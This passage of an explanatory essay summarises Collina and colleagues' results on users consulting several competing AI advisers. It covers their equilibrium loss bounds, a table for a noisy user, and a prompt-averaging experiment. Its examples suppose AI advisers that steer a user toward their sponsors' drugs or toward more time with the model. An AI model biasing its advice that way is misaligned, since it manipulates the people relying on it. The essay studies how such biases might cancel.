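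Limited memory makes cooperation possible, but doesn't ensure it. Two machines that always defect are also in equilibrium, however few states they have.

### Advisers with different faults

In *AI safety via debate*, two AI systems compete to persuade a judge. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) consider a user who consults several AI advisers that each try to influence what she does. In one of their examples, a doctor uses medical models sponsored by different drug companies. Each model gives weight to patients' welfare but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If one company's gain is always another's loss, these biases cancel when the models' utilities are averaged.

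More generally, the theory requires some weighted average of the advisers' utilities, perhaps shifted by a constant, to be within ε of the user's utility in every case, where utilities run from 0 to 1. The developers choose how their advisers will converse, and the user, knowing these choices, makes the best use of what the advisers tell her. If a single perfectly aligned adviser could lead her to the best action, then in every Nash equilibrium among the developers she loses at most 2ε in utility compared with having that adviser.

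To see why, suppose ε is zero, perfect advice is worth 0.9 to the user, and she gets only 0.6. If any adviser became fully helpful, the user's utility would rise by 0.3, and so would the weighted average of the advisers' utilities. At least one adviser would gain by becoming helpful, so the original situation was not an equilibrium. If ε isn't zero, the average can differ from the user's utility by ε both before and after the change, which gives the 2ε.

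The same argument works for advisers that only roughly optimize. If none could gain more than γ by switching, the user loses at most 2ε + γ.

### A user who chooses noisily

Collina and colleagues then consider a user who reports her beliefs honestly but doesn't always pick the action she thinks best. She chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(λ × its estimated utility), so a higher λ means fewer mistakes. Suppose that talking to an honest adviser always brings her estimates within η of the values she would calculate from everything she and the adviser know. With m actions to choose from, their results limit her loss, compared with the best use of all that information, to

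2ε + (2η + e^(4λη) − 1) + ln(m)/λ.

The three parts come from misaligned advisers, inaccurate estimates and noisy choices. With ε = 0.02, η = 0.001 and four actions, the bound is:

| λ | Misaligned advisers | Inaccurate estimates | Noisy choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.043 | 0.139 | 0.221 |
| 20 | 0.040 | 0.085 | 0.069 | 0.195 |
| 50 | 0.040 | 0.223 | 0.028 | 0.291 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.494 | 0.014 | 0.548 |

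The parts are added together, but they aren't independent, because λ also multiplies the estimation error. Above a λ of about 20, a more rational user gets a weaker guarantee. The proof requires her to act almost the same way whichever adviser becomes helpful, but a highly rational user may switch between two almost equally good actions because of a tiny difference in her estimates, and that switch may matter a great deal to the advisers. The table shows the worst case the proof allows, so she won't necessarily do worse in practice.

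The guarantee also takes a very long conversation if she and an adviser can only exchange estimates. For four actions and a 99% chance of success, the theorem calls for about 10¹⁵ rounds to bring η down to 0.1, and about 10²⁷ to reach the 0.001 used in the table. These figures also assume that her knowledge and the advisers' knowledge overlap in a suitable way.

These terms disappear if the user evaluates every adviser and then works only with the one that serves her best. She would choose any adviser that became fully helpful, so in equilibrium she loses at most 2ε compared with having a perfectly aligned adviser. This guarantee needs no assumption about how much she can learn from a conversation, but it again assumes that she chooses and acts optimally.

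### Do real advisers' faults cancel?

Collina and colleagues tested their assumption about averages by giving a language model 100 differently worded prompts to judge ethical scenarios and rate films. The best weighted average of the answers had about 52% less squared error than the best single prompt on the ethical scenarios, and about 71% less on the films. Equal weights did worse than the best single prompt on the films, but the theorem requires only that suitable weights exist. In small simulated markets with up to six advisers, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and adding a second adviser usually helped considerably.

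If advisers' errors are independent and zero on average, a large enough group of them will satisfy the assumption. With ten actions and ten possible states of the world, 415 advisers are enough to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% probability. But adding advisers won't cancel a bias they all share, as they might if every company wants its users to spend more time talking to its model.

The noisy user is also only partly bounded, because she makes mistakes when choosing but still draws exactly the right conclusions from every conversation. Collina and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the equilibria they assume are hard to compute. They say an important next step is to find protocols that don't need such unrealistic abilities.

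### How the limits enter the proofs

Each of these theorems has a term for the limited resource, such as the length of a proof, the number of states or the precision of a choice. Designers can therefore ask how much of that resource is enough, although Critch's theorem doesn't give a number and the number for conversations is impractically large.

The overhead also grows slowly or only additively, whereas a self-modifying agent's losses can multiply by a constant factor at every step. Critch's proof works because, for large k, its steps together need far fewer than k characters. The guarantees weaken quickly when errors compound, as when simulating programs miscopy moves or λ magnifies a poor estimate.

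None of the proofs relies on the assumption that a bounded agent will behave like an ideal one because the two are similar. Critch counted the proof steps in Löb's theorem again for programs that stop searching, and Collina and colleagues analyzed the noisy user's choices directly. Reasoning from the ideal would have given the wrong answer in Neyman's case, since machines with 99 states can cooperate for all 100 rounds, whereas unlimited players defect from the start.
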